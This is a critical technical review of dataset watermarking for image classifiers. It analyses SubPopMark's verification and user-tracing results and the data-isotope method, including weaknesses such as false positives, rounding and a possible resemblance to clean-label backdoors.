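The shared marker can show that someone trained on the dataset, but not which authorised user leaked it. To identify the leaker, the owner gives each user a slightly different copy. She assigns the user a secret key and hashes it with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length number. That number seeds a random generator, which produces the starting noise for one new pattern per class. Each key always produces the same noise, which is unrelated to the noise from any other key.

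The owner then optimises these patterns in the same way as the shared ones, with one extra term in the loss: the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the user's pattern and for the shared pattern of the same class. Lowering it keeps the two patterns apart, so that adding one doesn't interfere with reading the other. A marked image in user j's copy is

x̃′ = x̃ + δ_y + δ̂_yʲ

where δ̂ʲ stands for that user's patterns.

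No term in the loss keeps one user's patterns different from another's. Liang and colleagues rely on different starting noise to lead the optimisation to different end points, which is plausible because the loss has many local minima. However, every user's dog pattern has to make the surrogate more certain of "dog", so the patterns may well have something in common. In the paper's test with ten users, models did respond to other users' patterns, although usually less than to the ones they were trained on.

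The key reproduces a marker's starting noise, but the finished pattern also depends on the surrogate's starting weights, the choice of marked images and the order of training. An owner who needs the marker later has to record all of these or store the marker itself.

Two users who compare their copies could defeat the scheme. If the owner marks the same images for everyone, the images that differ between the copies are the marked ones. At r = 10%, the users can discard those and keep the other 90% of the dataset, which contains neither marker. If the owner marks different images in each copy, the comparison still exposes them, because each marked image differs from the unmarked version in the other copy. SubPopMark is designed for a leak by a single user who doesn't know about the markers.

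### Three accuracies and a nearest match

The owner reads the markers by preparing three versions of a labelled test set and measuring the suspect model's accuracy on each. The figures below are averages after 50 passes of training on CIFAR-10, distilled by gradient matching to 50 images per class and marked at r = 10%.

| Test set | Added to each test image | Reference models | Marked models |
|---|---|---|---|
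| Standard | Nothing | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| Verification | Shared pattern for the true class | 54.0% | 79.8% |
| Tracing | Shared pattern and the user's pattern for the true class | 57.7% | 82.6% |

Only the tracing images carry the same combination of patterns as the marked images in a released copy. No released image carries the shared pattern alone, so the verification test also depends on the model responding to part of a combination it learned as a whole. Judging by the figures, the model seems to respond to the shared pattern even when it appears alone.

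Liang and colleagues call the three accuracies together a behaviour signature. The owner compares the suspect's signature with a bank of signatures from models whose history she knows, some trained on the unmarked distilled set and others on users' copies. She can train these models herself because the datasets are so small. By default they are small image networks of two kinds, ConvNet and AlexNet, but the suspect may be of another kind. She gives the suspect the verdict attached to the most similar signature in the bank, including a user's name if there is one. To trace a leak, she needs to measure the third accuracy separately for each user's patterns.

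The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two signatures, a·b / (‖a‖·‖b‖). For the reference and marked signatures in the table, the dot product is about 12,239 and the lengths are about 97.1 and 127.8, so

cosine ≈ 12,239 / (97.1 × 127.8) ≈ 0.986

which is an angle of about 9.6°. (The printed rule selects the bank entry with the smallest "distance" and then defines distance as cosine similarity, which would select the least similar model. Presumably the code uses one minus the cosine.)

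A small angle between the marked and reference signatures can be enough to tell them apart if the signatures are stable. Suppose the suspect is a marked model trained for 100 passes instead of 50, with a signature of (55.9, 78.9, 81.5). Its signature is about 0.3° from the marked signature and more than 9° from the reference signature, so it clearly matches the marked one. Each accuracy varies by one or two percentage points between repeated runs, which shifts the angle by roughly a degree or less.

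Differences in overall ability are more of a problem. The cosine ignores a signature's length, so raising a model's scores by 20% on all three tests doesn't change how it compares with the bank. This should help when the suspect's architecture differs from those in the bank. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a good classifier has little room to improve on marked images. If the bank held only the two signatures in the table, a suspect with equal accuracy on both marked tests would count as infringing only if that accuracy were about 18% higher, in relative terms, than its accuracy on clean images. This is impossible for a model with a clean accuracy above about 85%.

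An infringing model that scores 95%, 99% and 99% would be about 2° from the reference signature and 8° from the marked one, so the rule would clear it. A model trained only on 500 distilled images is unlikely to be that good at CIFAR-10, but one trained on those images and many real photographs could be. The owner would then need stronger models in her bank, and she may not have the data to train them.

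The rule also cannot return "none of these", because every suspect gets the verdict of its nearest neighbour, however distant. All the innocent models in the bank were trained on the unmarked distilled set, but a real innocent trainer may never have used any version of it. Elsewhere the paper describes a simpler test, based on clean accuracy minus accuracy on the verification set. That difference is 2.5 points for the reference models and −23.8 for the marked ones, which is much easier to interpret than an angle. A suspect counts as infringing if its difference is "approximately equal" to that of a marked model, but the paper sets no tolerance.

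Both rules use accuracy, although the theory behind SubPopMark concerns confidence in the top label. The owner therefore needs only the model's predicted labels, so she can test an interface that hides probabilities. However, she loses most of the signal on images the model already classifies correctly. Distilled data suit this kind of test because models trained on them make many mistakes that the marker can correct. In the CIFAR-10 example, the marked models misclassify 44% of clean images.

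### The marker gives away the label

Each verification image carries the pattern for its true class, so a model that classified images by the pattern alone could score 100%.

This makes the rise from 56.0% to 79.8% hard to interpret, since it could come from a learned label hint as well as from familiarity with a subpopulation. Liang and colleagues' results at larger marking shares fit the label hint better. At r = 30%, marked models classified 98% of the verification images correctly but only 45% of the clean ones.

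Models may be able to read some of the label information without training on the marker. On FashionMNIST, reference models that had never seen the shared marker were 79.0% accurate on clean images and 85.2% accurate on the verification set. The first term of the marker loss would explain this, since it favours patterns that push the surrogate's prediction towards the class, and other models may respond to the same features. On CIFAR-10, however, the reference models were slightly less accurate on the verification set than on clean images.

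The marker can still work as evidence. If the suspect model recognizes the pattern and reference models don't, the suspect probably learned it somewhere. But a label hint could also mislead the model about a cat that carries the dog pattern, so SubPopMark may not be as harmless as claimed. The owner could test for this by putting patterns on images of the wrong class. If accuracy still rose, that would support the familiarity explanation, and if the answers followed the patterns, the marker would be acting as a label hint. None of SubPopMark's three test sets contains such images.

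Jang, Han and colleagues, in *Rethinking Data Bias*, based their watermark on the label hint. They hid an image from a second dataset in each marked photograph, chosen according to the photograph's label, so all marked aeroplanes, for example, concealed pictures of one type of clothing. The labels remained correct, and half of the training images carried a mark. To test a model, they added the hidden mark to the average of all the training images instead of to a photograph. This input contains no recognisable object, so a model that never learned the marks should do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. Four kinds of network trained on unmarked CIFAR-10 scored between 9.7% and 10.3%, while the same networks trained on the marked version scored between 48% and 54%.

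## What SubPopMark's experiments show

Liang and colleagues tested SubPopMark on distilled versions of four image datasets: CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of digits from house numbers). They used five distillation methods: gradient matching; trajectory matching; distribution matching, which makes the features of synthetic images resemble those of real ones; DSA, which adds image augmentation to gradient matching; and DATM, a later form of trajectory matching. They used gradient matching and DSA on all four datasets, but distribution matching only on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class.

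The experiments then trained five kinds of convolutional network (ConvNet, AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 and ResNet34) on the distilled images for 50 or 100 passes. ConvNet is the easiest case for the owner because she uses it as the surrogate to make the markers, and it is one of the two architectures in her bank, along with AlexNet. Marking a dataset took less than a minute in most cases.

### More marked images, worse clean accuracy

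The marking share r controls a trade-off between the strength of the signal and the usefulness of the dataset. The table gives average accuracies after 50 passes of training on CIFAR-10, distilled by gradient matching to 50 images per class. Here r is a share of the whole distilled dataset.

| r | Clean images, reference models | Clean images, marked models | Verification images, reference models | Verification images, marked models |
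|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 79.8% |
| 20% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 56.4% | 95.9% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 44.6% | 53.2% | 98.3% |

At r = 10%, marking lowers clean accuracy by about half a point, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. Doubling the share to 20% widens the gap between marked and reference models on verification images from 26 points to 40, but clean accuracy falls to nearly 8 points below the reference. At 30%, it is 11 points below. The paper compares no shares below 10% or between 10% and 20%, so it doesn't show at what share the loss of accuracy begins.

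The loss of accuracy from marking 20% of the images is surprisingly large. In *Post Training Quantization for Efficient Dataset Condensation*, Tran and Bae (2026) list accuracies of 60.6% for CIFAR-10 distilled by DSA to 50 images per class and 52.1% for ten per class. Distilling to a fifth as many images lowers accuracy by 8.5 points, and marking only a fifth of the images lowers it almost as much. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests that marking images lowers accuracy more than leaving them out would, probably because the model learns to rely on the patterns instead of ordinary features.

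Clean accuracy falls less on other datasets. At r = 20%, it drops from 24.4% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 with ten images per class, and from 80.9% to 77.2% on FashionMNIST with 50 per class. The SVHN results are hard to use because most of the figures for r = 20% and r = 30% are identical, apparently through a copying error.

### The shift in confidence

Besides accuracy, Liang and colleagues compared the distributions of top-label confidence in reference and marked models, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. A distance of 0.33 means that, at some confidence level, the share of images below that level differs by 33 percentage points between the two models.

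| Distilled dataset | Clean images | Verification images | Tracing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 per class | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 per class | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 per class | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| FashionMNIST, 50 per class | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| SVHN, 50 per class | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The distances are small on clean images and larger on marked ones in every row, as the theory predicts. They are largest on tracing images, which most closely resemble the marked training images. The distance has no sign, so it can't show by itself that the marked models are more confident, though their higher accuracy makes that likely. The p-values for the marked images are mostly tiny, but they concern differences across images, not the chance of accusing an innocent trainer.

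The signal also depends on how much distilled data there is. With 10 CIFAR-10 images per class, the distance on verification images is 0.10, less than a third of the distance with 50 per class.

### Verification works best on the owner's own architecture

Liang and colleagues define the verification success rate as the share of tested models whose nearest match in the bank gives the right verdict. For CIFAR-10 distilled by gradient matching to 50 images per class, the rate after 50 passes was 98% on ConvNet, 78% on AlexNet, 77% on VGG11, 60% on ResNet18 and 59% on ResNet34.

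The full results contain 250 success rates, one for each tested combination of dataset, distillation method, size, architecture and training length. SubPopMark describes verification as "consistently high" and above 80% in most cases. The second claim is true, since 135 of the 250 rates (54%) are above 80%, but these are concentrated in the CIFAR-100 and ConvNet results.

| Dataset | ConvNet: rates above 80% | Other four networks: rates above 80% | Lowest and highest rate |
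|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14 of 20 | 22 of 80 | 28%, 99% |
| FashionMNIST | 6 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 50%, 100% |
| SVHN | 7 of 8 | 18 of 32 | 50%, 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 of 14 | 50 of 56 | 63%, 100% |

On the three datasets with ten classes, only 44 of 144 rates for networks other than ConvNet are above 80%. These networks are the more realistic test, since an owner rarely knows the suspect's architecture. Including AlexNet in the bank doesn't seem to have helped much, since it passed 80% in 11 of 36 cases, while VGG11, which wasn't in the bank, passed in 15. The markers may not transfer fully from the ConvNet surrogate to other networks.

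The worst rate, 28%, was for ResNet18 trained on a version of CIFAR-10 that DATM had distilled to ten images per class. Training for 100 passes instead of 50 raised it to 64%, and raised ResNet34's rate from 67% to 95%. An owner doesn't know how long the suspect trained either.

Nine of the rates are exactly 50%, seven of them for ResNets on FashionMNIST. The repeated 50% suggests that half of the tested models were not trained on the marked data. If so, the method probably classified every model the same way in these cases, which is no more accurate than random guessing.

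#### Where the gap is too small

FashionMNIST is difficult partly because its reference models gain about 6 points from the shared marker, at all three marking shares. Marked models gain about 14 points at r = 10%, so roughly two-fifths of that rise would appear even in a model that hadn't trained on the marked data. Liang and colleagues describe the reference models' gap as close to zero, which isn't true for FashionMNIST. An owner who took any clear rise as proof of training would accuse people who hadn't used the data.

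Marked and reference models are also harder for the nearest-match rule to separate on FashionMNIST, where their average signatures are only about 4° apart, compared with 10° on CIFAR-10 and 17° on CIFAR-100. That gap was enough for the rule to work when suspect and bank shared the ConvNet architecture, but for VGG11 and the two ResNets, no success rate on FashionMNIST exceeded 70%.

Better distilled data also seem harder to protect. On CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, ConvNet verification after 50 passes succeeded at least 97% of the time with gradient matching, distribution matching and DSA, but only 69% with trajectory matching and 71% with DATM. The last two methods produce more useful datasets, with accuracies that Tran and Bae list as 71.6% and 76.1%, compared with 63.0% for distribution matching and 60.6% for DSA. Verification is probably harder with these datasets because more accurate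 models make fewer mistakes for the marker to correct. That would also explain the good verification results on CIFAR-100, where even DATM reaches only 55% accuracy with 50 images per class. It can't be the whole explanation, because most ConvNet tests on FashionMNIST succeeded despite clean accuracy near 80%.

#### One rate for two kinds of error

A verification success rate counts both the infringing models that the method catches and the innocent models that it clears. The SubPopMark paper doesn't report a false positive rate. *Data Taggants* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier dataset verification methods, which it says have no guarantee against false positives.

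Two results for ResNet18 on SVHN, distilled by DSA to ten images per class, suggest that false positives could be common in some settings. Verification succeeded 50% of the time after 50 passes, while in the same setting the method identified the right user for 97% of leaked copies. According to the paper's formulas, both results come from the nearest match in the same bank. A model matched to the right user also counts as infringing, so at least 97% of the infringing models should have been classified correctly. If half of the models in the verification test were innocent, the overall rate could be 50% only if the method flagged nearly all of the innocent ones as infringing. This calculation assumes an even split and code that follows the formulas, but it shows that a single success rate can conceal many false positives.

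#### Transformers

Liang and colleagues also tried transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. They made extra markers with a small transformer, ViT-Tiny, and added its signatures to the bank. They tested three transformers not in the bank on the three ten-class datasets. Verification succeeded between 87% and 100% of the time on CaiT-Small. On ViT-Small and Swin, the success rate ranged from 51% to 98%, and only 5 of the 24 rates were above 80%.

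Adding the transformer marker appears to weaken verification of ConvNets when the dataset is very small. With ten FashionMNIST images per class, the ConvNet verification rate after 50 passes was 75%, compared with 100% for gradient matching without the transformer marker. With 50 images per class, the rate was still 99%. An owner can prepare for more than one family of architectures, but she has to choose them in advance and may have to fit several patterns into very few images.

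### Naming the user who leaked the data

To test tracing, Liang and colleagues made a copy of CIFAR-10 for each of ten users, using gradient matching to distill each copy to 50 images per class. They trained models on each copy and measured how much each user's tracing images raised accuracy above the clean level.

After 50 passes, models gained between 21.7 and 43.5 points on tracing images for the user whose copy they had trained on, and between 6.3 and 22.6 points on other users' tracing images. For all ten copies, the gain was largest on the right user's images, by at least 7.7 points, and the right user also ranked first after 100 passes. But the ranges overlap slightly, so the owner can't apply one threshold to every user. She has to test all the users' patterns on the suspect model and compare the results.

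The rises for the wrong users may come from the shared marker, which every tracing image carries, and not from the patterns having a lot in common. In the same setting, the marker on its own raised accuracy by about 24 points, more than any of the rises for wrong users. The models may therefore be responding to the marker, with the wrong user's pattern weakening that response.

The tracing success rates are less encouraging than the ten-user comparison. In the same setting, tracing succeeded 82% of the time on ConvNet after 50 passes and 92% after 100. The corresponding rates were 34% and 35% on AlexNet, and 37% and 30% on ResNet34. Random guessing among ten users would succeed 10% of the time, so the models clearly retain some information about the user. But a wrong answer could lead the owner to blame an innocent user.

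Of the tracing rates for all 250 combinations, 114 are above 80%. All 70 CIFAR-100 rates are at least 87%, but only 44 of the 180 rates for the other three datasets are above 80%. The lowest rate is 9%, for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. Some of the figures need checking. The five FashionMNIST rates for gradient matching after 100 passes are the same at ten images per class as at 50, and a later table in the paper gives one of them as 67% instead of 82%.

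Part of the weakness may come from the matching rule. Choosing the user whose patterns produce the largest rise would identify the right user for every average in the ten-user comparison. Liang and colleagues define such a rule, but they calculate the success rates from the nearest signature instead. Since that signature also depends on the suspect's architecture and general accuracy, comparing the users' patterns directly might work better on unfamiliar networks.

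### A marker fainter than one grey level

To see what the marker loss contributes, Liang and colleagues removed either its two faintness terms or its label-agreement and CLIP terms, then trained ConvNets on seven distilled datasets. With all four terms, verification succeeded 77% to 100% of the time. Without the faintness terms, it succeeded at least 98% of the time, but the images were visibly noisy. Without the label-agreement and CLIP terms, the patterns were fainter than with all four, but verification succeeded only 48% to 67% of the time.

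The second result is almost inevitable, since an optimisation that rewards only faintness will shrink the pattern towards nothing. The experiment also removes the label-agreement term and the CLIP term together, so it can't show which of them is responsible for the effect.

The paper measures faintness by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which a higher number means a smaller change:

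PSNR = 20·log₁₀(largest possible pixel value / typical change)

"Typical change" here means the root mean square, the square root of the average squared change. CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class has a PSNR of 59.3 decibels. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number of grey levels from 0 to 255, so 59.3 decibels corresponds to a change of 255 / 10^(59.3/20), or about 0.28 grey levels. If the average includes the 90% of images that carry no mark, the change in each marked image is √10 times as large, or about 0.88 grey levels.

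The ablation gives some support to the larger figure. Without the faintness terms, the paper reports a PSNR between 8 and 11 decibels. Noise with variance 1, added to a tenth of the images and measured against a peak value of 1, has a PSNR of 10 decibels, which is within that range. The strength still depends on how the code scales pixels, but the typical change is less than one grey level on either reading.

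#### Rounding

Storing the images in an ordinary image file makes a pattern this faint noisier but doesn't remove it. Distilled images usually contain fractional pixel values, which the file rounds to whole numbers. If a pixel has the value 127.3, adding 0.28 gives 127.58, which rounds to 128 instead of 127. A pixel at 127.1 would still round to 127. If the fractions are evenly spread, a change of 0.28 alters about 28% of the pixels by a full level.

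The owner's test images are more vulnerable to rounding. Ordinary photographs already have whole pixel values, so any change of less than half a level disappears. Adding 0.28 to 127 and rounding, for example, gives 127. If the pattern's values follow a normal distribution with a typical size of 0.28, only about 7% of them survive. At 0.88, about 57% do. If the owner can reach the suspect model only through an interface that accepts standard image files, she could lose much of her signal before the model receives the image. She could make the pattern stronger for the test, but would then need to check how innocent models respond to it.

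The same problem arises with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a model. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that rounding rarely affects an attack that changes pixels by 10% of their range, but matters for much fainter attacks. Its remedy is to search among whole pixel values after rounding, changing one at a time, until the attack works again. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) likewise finds that rounding has almost no effect on large changes but may make faint ones less successful. An owner could adapt the same remedy by including rounding when optimising the marker. Liang and colleagues report no test with rounded images.

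A trainer could also reduce precision much further. Tran and Bae stored distilled CIFAR-10 images with two bits per value, which allows four levels, and chose the levels separately for each small patch of an image. Accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 48.9% at full precision. They didn't test watermarks, but in a patch whose values span 60 grey levels, the four stored levels would be 20 grey levels apart, more than twenty times the size of SubPopMark's typical change. A trainer who compressed the images to save space might therefore weaken the marker without knowing it was there.

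### Do the markers act as backdoors?

Liang and colleagues call SubPopMark harmless because it keeps the correct labels and makes models better on marked images. In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) propose measuring harm by a "harmful degree", the share of the owner's verification images that a marked model misclassifies. A relative version subtracts the share that a reference model misclassifies.

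SubPopMark does well by this measure. In the CIFAR-10 example at r = 10%, marked models misclassify 20% of the verification images and reference models misclassify 46%, so the relative harm is −26 percentage points. But the score would be the same if adding the dog pattern to any cat image made marked models classify it as a dog, because the owner never puts the dog pattern on a cat.

A model can learn a backdoor from correctly labeled data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such a backdoor in *Narcissus*, without changing any labels. They adjusted a pattern until it made a surrogate model more certain that images of birds were birds, which is the same objective as SubPopMark's label-agreement term. They then added the pattern to 25 bird images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The trained model classified 97% of test images from other classes as birds when they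 carried the pattern. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a model trained without the pattern.

The optimisation made the backdoor effective. When Zeng and colleagues added two patterns they hadn't optimised this way to the same number of bird images, the trained models classified only 1.4% and 2.6% of other images as birds. SubPopMark's supposed safeguard therefore has the same form as the term that made this backdoor work.

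SubPopMark's patterns are far fainter than the bird pattern, which changed pixels by up to 16 grey levels in training and which Zeng and colleagues made three times as strong for the test. The fainter patterns should be less able to override what is in the picture. But SubPopMark at r = 10% marks about a tenth of every class, while Zeng and colleagues marked one bird image in 200. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

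On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, SubPopMark's patterns can greatly affect a model's decisions. With ten images per class and r = 20%, marked models classified 21% of clean images correctly after 50 passes. When the owner added the shared pattern and the user's pattern for the true class, accuracy rose to 90%, so the patterns changed a wrong answer to the right one for at least 69% of the images. Reference models scored 16% on the same marked images, so the effect comes from training.

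From the model's side, this is close to what a backdoor does, since the pattern makes the model choose a different label than it otherwise would. The model has no separate access to the correct label, so it can't follow the pattern only when the pattern is right. The rest of the image could still protect the user. A dog that the model mistakes for a cat probably still looks somewhat like a dog, so the dog pattern needs only a small effect to change the label. It would need a larger effect to change the label of a clear photograph of a cat.

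The claim of harmlessness is supported only for images with the right pattern for their class. Settling it would require a test with patterns on images of the wrong class. The test should include reference models, because a pattern that also misleads them would be an ordinary adversarial change rather than an effect of training on the marked data.

If the patterns work on the wrong class, keeping them secret won't fully protect users. Two users whose copies have different marked images could subtract the unmarked version of an image from the marked one. That would give them the combined pattern for its class, which they could add to any image.

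### Conditions outside the experiments

Liang and colleagues don't compare SubPopMark with any other watermark, so their results can't show whether it detects unauthorised training better than an existing method when the same share of the data is marked. The innocent models they tested were all trained on the unmarked distilled dataset, as were those in the bank.

In SubPopMark's experiments, every suspect model learned only from distilled images, at most 10,000 of them and often only a few hundred. The experiments didn't test fine-tuning or mixing the distilled images with outside data. Someone with a leaked copy of the distilled images could easily add them to a larger collection of photographs, or train on them first and then continue on other data. Either would probably produce a more accurate model, and SubPopMark's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that more accurate models are harder to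 identify.

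## Data isotopes: reading a mark from the probability of a wrong label

In SubPopMark, the data owner adds each pattern only to test images of the class it belongs to. Four years earlier, Wenger and colleagues had the owner add the mark to test images from other classes. To look for a mark in a model's "dog" class, the owner adds it to images of cats, ships and other things that aren't dogs, and measures how much the probability of "dog" rises. Wenger and colleagues called the marked training images data isotopes, after chemical isotopes, which behave much like the ordinary element but can be detected. Later watermarks have kept this kind of test image. For example, *X-Mark* (2026), which protects medical datasets, checks whether the model assigns marked images from other classes to the target class.

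Isotopes require little work from the owner, who doesn't train any models or choose the labels. But most of her photographs with the same mark have to end up under one label. This happens automatically with faces, because each person has their own label. With objects, she has to guess which photographs the trainer will label the same way. For example, she might use one mark for her cat photographs and another for her dog photographs. She also needs a few hundred similar images from other classes for the test.

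### Blending in a second picture

The owner chooses a picture t that looks nothing like her own photographs and blends it into some of them with the usual formula, x′ = (1 − b)·x + b·t. A mask determines which pixels she blends. In most of the experiments, t is a random photograph from ImageNet. The owner doesn't have to optimise it, whereas Liang and colleagues need a surrogate model to produce their patterns.

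Her images lose some quality because the method is so simple. At b = 0.4, the strength Wenger and colleagues mostly used, a pixel with the value 100 under a mark pixel of 200 becomes 140. That is a change of 40 grey levels, compared with less than one for SubPopMark. The second picture is visible, as in a double exposure. Wenger and colleagues argue that people who care about privacy will tolerate some distortion and that many already post photographs with heavy filters. They leave fainter marks to future work.

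### The verifier

Once the model is public, the owner proceeds as follows:

1. She queries it with ordinary photographs to find the label that the trainer probably gave to her marked ones.
2. She gathers images that belong to other labels and picks an unused mark t′ of the same kind as t. If t is an ImageNet photograph, t′ is another ImageNet photograph.
3. She draws 250 of the images and makes two copies of each, one with t and one with t′, at the strength she used before.
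4. She sends all 500 copies to the model and records the probability of the suspected label.
5. She runs a paired one-sided t-test on the 250 differences. The round passes if the p-value is below 0.1.
6. She repeats steps 3 to 5 until she has five rounds, and concludes that the trainer used her marked photographs if 60% of them pass.

The description in the text requires three passes out of five. The printed algorithm requires more than 60%, which would be four.

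The test in step 5 divides the average difference by its standard error:

t-statistic = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is 250. If the true mark raises the probability of "dog" by 0.02 more than the unused mark on average, and s is 0.15, the statistic is about 2.1 and the p-value about 0.02. With the lenient threshold of 0.1, an average difference of 0.012 would be enough. Pairing helps because each image serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter that some cats look more like dogs than others.

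The test compares images carrying the owner's mark with images carrying an unused mark, rather than with clean images, because a model can respond to a mark it has never trained on. Any strong overlay hides part of the original image, which tends to spread probability over the other labels. Suppose the average probability of "dog" is 0.01 on clean images, 0.03 with an unused mark and 0.03 with the owner's mark. A comparison with clean images would show a threefold rise, even though the owner's mark has no more effect than the unused one. If her mark raises the probability to 0.10 instead, the comparison with the unused mark shows the additional effect.

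This control removes only the effects that the two marks share. If t is a photograph of a wolf and t′ is a photograph of a teapot, t will probably raise the probability of "dog" more than t′ does, whether or not the trainer used t.

### Mark strength against marking share

Wenger and colleagues varied both quantities on PubFig, a dataset of celebrity faces, using 65 people as classes. They put a different mark in each of 20 classes and recorded how often the verifier detected the true mark. Here the marking share r is the fraction of a class's images that carry its mark, so if the classes are equally large, r = 10% means that each mark appears in about 0.15% of the whole dataset.

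| Marking share r | b = 0.1 or 0.2 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 0% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strength of the mark matters far more than the share of the class that carries it. A mark at b = 0.6 on 1% of the class worked every time, while one at b = 0.3 on half of the class worked 76% of the time. In the model with a single weight for the mark, the early effect grows with r·b², so the fainter mark should have had about twelve times the effect of the stronger one. A real network seems to learn little from the overlay unless it stands out from the photograph. The PubFig models also started from a network already trained on other faces, which may have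 tended to ignore faint textures that don't help tell people apart.

This is inconvenient for the owner because a stronger mark is easier to notice. She can't make up for a faint mark by using it more often, at least on this dataset.

The required combination of b and r differs between datasets. On FaceScrub, which has 530 people, the verifier needed b of at least 0.4 and r of at least 15% when only one class carried a mark. On CIFAR-100, with b = 0.4 and r = 1% (about five images), it detected a mark in 60% of cases.

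Someone whose face is its own class can easily mark 10% of the class, since she only has to mark a tenth of the photographs of her that the trainer collects. This is much harder for someone who contributes a few pictures to a class like "dog" along with thousands of strangers. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they hardly explored such cases.

### Marks that failed

On CIFAR-100, Wenger and colleagues also tried three other kinds of mark in a single class: a square of blacked-out pixels, randomly scattered blacked-out pixels, and a picture of Hello Kitty. They tested each at six strengths and six shares. The detection rate never exceeded 40% for the square or 25% for the random pixels. For Hello Kitty, it reached 75% at b = 0.3 and r = 5% but stayed at or below 8% at b = 0.6, where the mark should have been easiest to learn.

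All three raised the label's probability compared with clean images, but failed because they didn't reliably raise it more than an unused mark did. Radioactive data's trial with Gaussian noise had run into the same problem, since any noise made the models more confident. Wenger and colleagues conclude that a mark needs rich and unusual features like those of an arbitrary photograph, which a black square doesn't have.

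### How often the verifier accuses the innocent

To measure false positives, Wenger and colleagues swapped the two marks. They counted how often, in a model trained on t, the unused mark t′ raised the label's probability significantly more than t did. With b = 0.4 and r = 25% of one class, this never happened on CIFAR-100, PubFig or FaceScrub, but it happened 40% of the time on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. They attribute the GTSRB result to a simple network that may memorise less.

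The swap measures how often the wrong mark wins in a model that trained on the right one. An accused trainer would care about the false positive rate for a model that trained on neither. *Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) pointed out that this rate has to come from comparing two marks the model never trained on. Suppose the owner's mark raises the probability by 10 percentage points and two unused marks raise it by 5 and 1. Swapping the true mark with either unused one gives no false positive, but testing the unused marks against each other does.

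They ran the original code on CIFAR-100 with 50 marked classes and 50 unused marks. Measured as before, detection was 99.63% with no false positives. When they compared unused marks with each other, the verifier reported a detection 37% of the time in one order and 34.6% in the other, or 35.8% on average. If both orders used the same pairs, the verifier found a significant difference for about 72% of pairs, although the model had never seen either mark.

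The five rounds don't prevent this because they all compare the same two marks. If those marks had exactly the same average effect, each round would pass 10% of the time, and three or more of five independent rounds would pass less than 1% of the time. But two different photographs almost never have exactly the same effect. With 250 pairs, the t-test picks up even a small difference, and repeating the test finds it again. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 10⁻⁸ helps only partly. Chen and Pattabiraman still got 1.9% false positives, and detection fell to 86.4%. They recommend comparing the owner's mark with many unused marks instead of one.

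Wenger and colleagues had noticed that the verifier gives random results on two unused marks, even after ten rounds. Wenger (2023), in *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that covers the same experiments, calls this expected. It is still a serious weakness, because an owner whose photographs the trainer never used would be testing two unused marks.

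Some of the original results look like chance differences between marks. On CIFAR-100 at b = 0.2, detection was 60% when 5% of the class carried the mark and zero when half of it did, which is unlikely to reflect learning. The many zeros in the PubFig table are also odd, because a mark that the model hasn't learned is no different from an unused one and should sometimes have beaten it by chance. Chen and Pattabiraman also found and fixed a bug that put the two marks on different sets of images. The bug would have made the supposedly paired test less sensitive, and might account for some of the zeros if it affected those runs.

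The detection rates remain high after the correction. Models clearly learned the blended photographs, and the true mark nearly always scored higher than an unused one. But the correction means that a positive result from this verifier is not strong evidence against a particular trainer.

### Larger models and commercial services

The verifier detected an average of 96% of marks on ImageNet when up to 100 of the 1,000 classes were marked, with b = 0.4 and r = 10% of each marked class. Wenger and colleagues also uploaded marked CIFAR-100 data to Google's Vertex AI, which trains a model without revealing its architecture or training procedure. The detection rate there was 100% with one marked class and 89% with 20. The swapped comparison gave false positive rates of 2% on ImageNet and 0% and 7% on Vertex AI, but these rates have the same flaw as the earlier figures.

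The Vertex AI result is useful because an owner wouldn't know the trainer's methods either. But it doesn't cover commercial facial recognition services, the case that motivated the work. These services usually convert a photograph into features and search a database for the closest match, so they don't have one output label per person.

Wenger and colleagues therefore ran a different experiment on Amazon Rekognition. They enrolled 100 people in a database with 100 photographs each, some of them marked, and then submitted marked photographs as queries. When the exact photograph was in the database, it was always the top match. New photographs with a mark from the database returned at least one marked photograph 80% of the time, at an average rank of 4.8. Such a query can help someone find out whether her pictures are in a database, although, as Wenger and colleagues say, an unmarked copy of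 the picture would work too. It can't show whether the company used her pictures to train the network that computes the features.

### Several owners in one model

If isotopes became popular, a training set would contain many people's marks. Wenger and colleagues tested this case by marking between 5% and 50% of the classes, with b = 0.4 and 10% of each class marked (r = 10%). They also imagined a third party who knows all the marks and checks whether each one raises the probability of its own label and not of another owner's.

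| Dataset | Classes | Marks detected | Marks told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| PubFig | 65 | 64–100% | 70–100% |
| FaceScrub | 530 | 85–100% | 70–75% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 72–100% | 20–72% |

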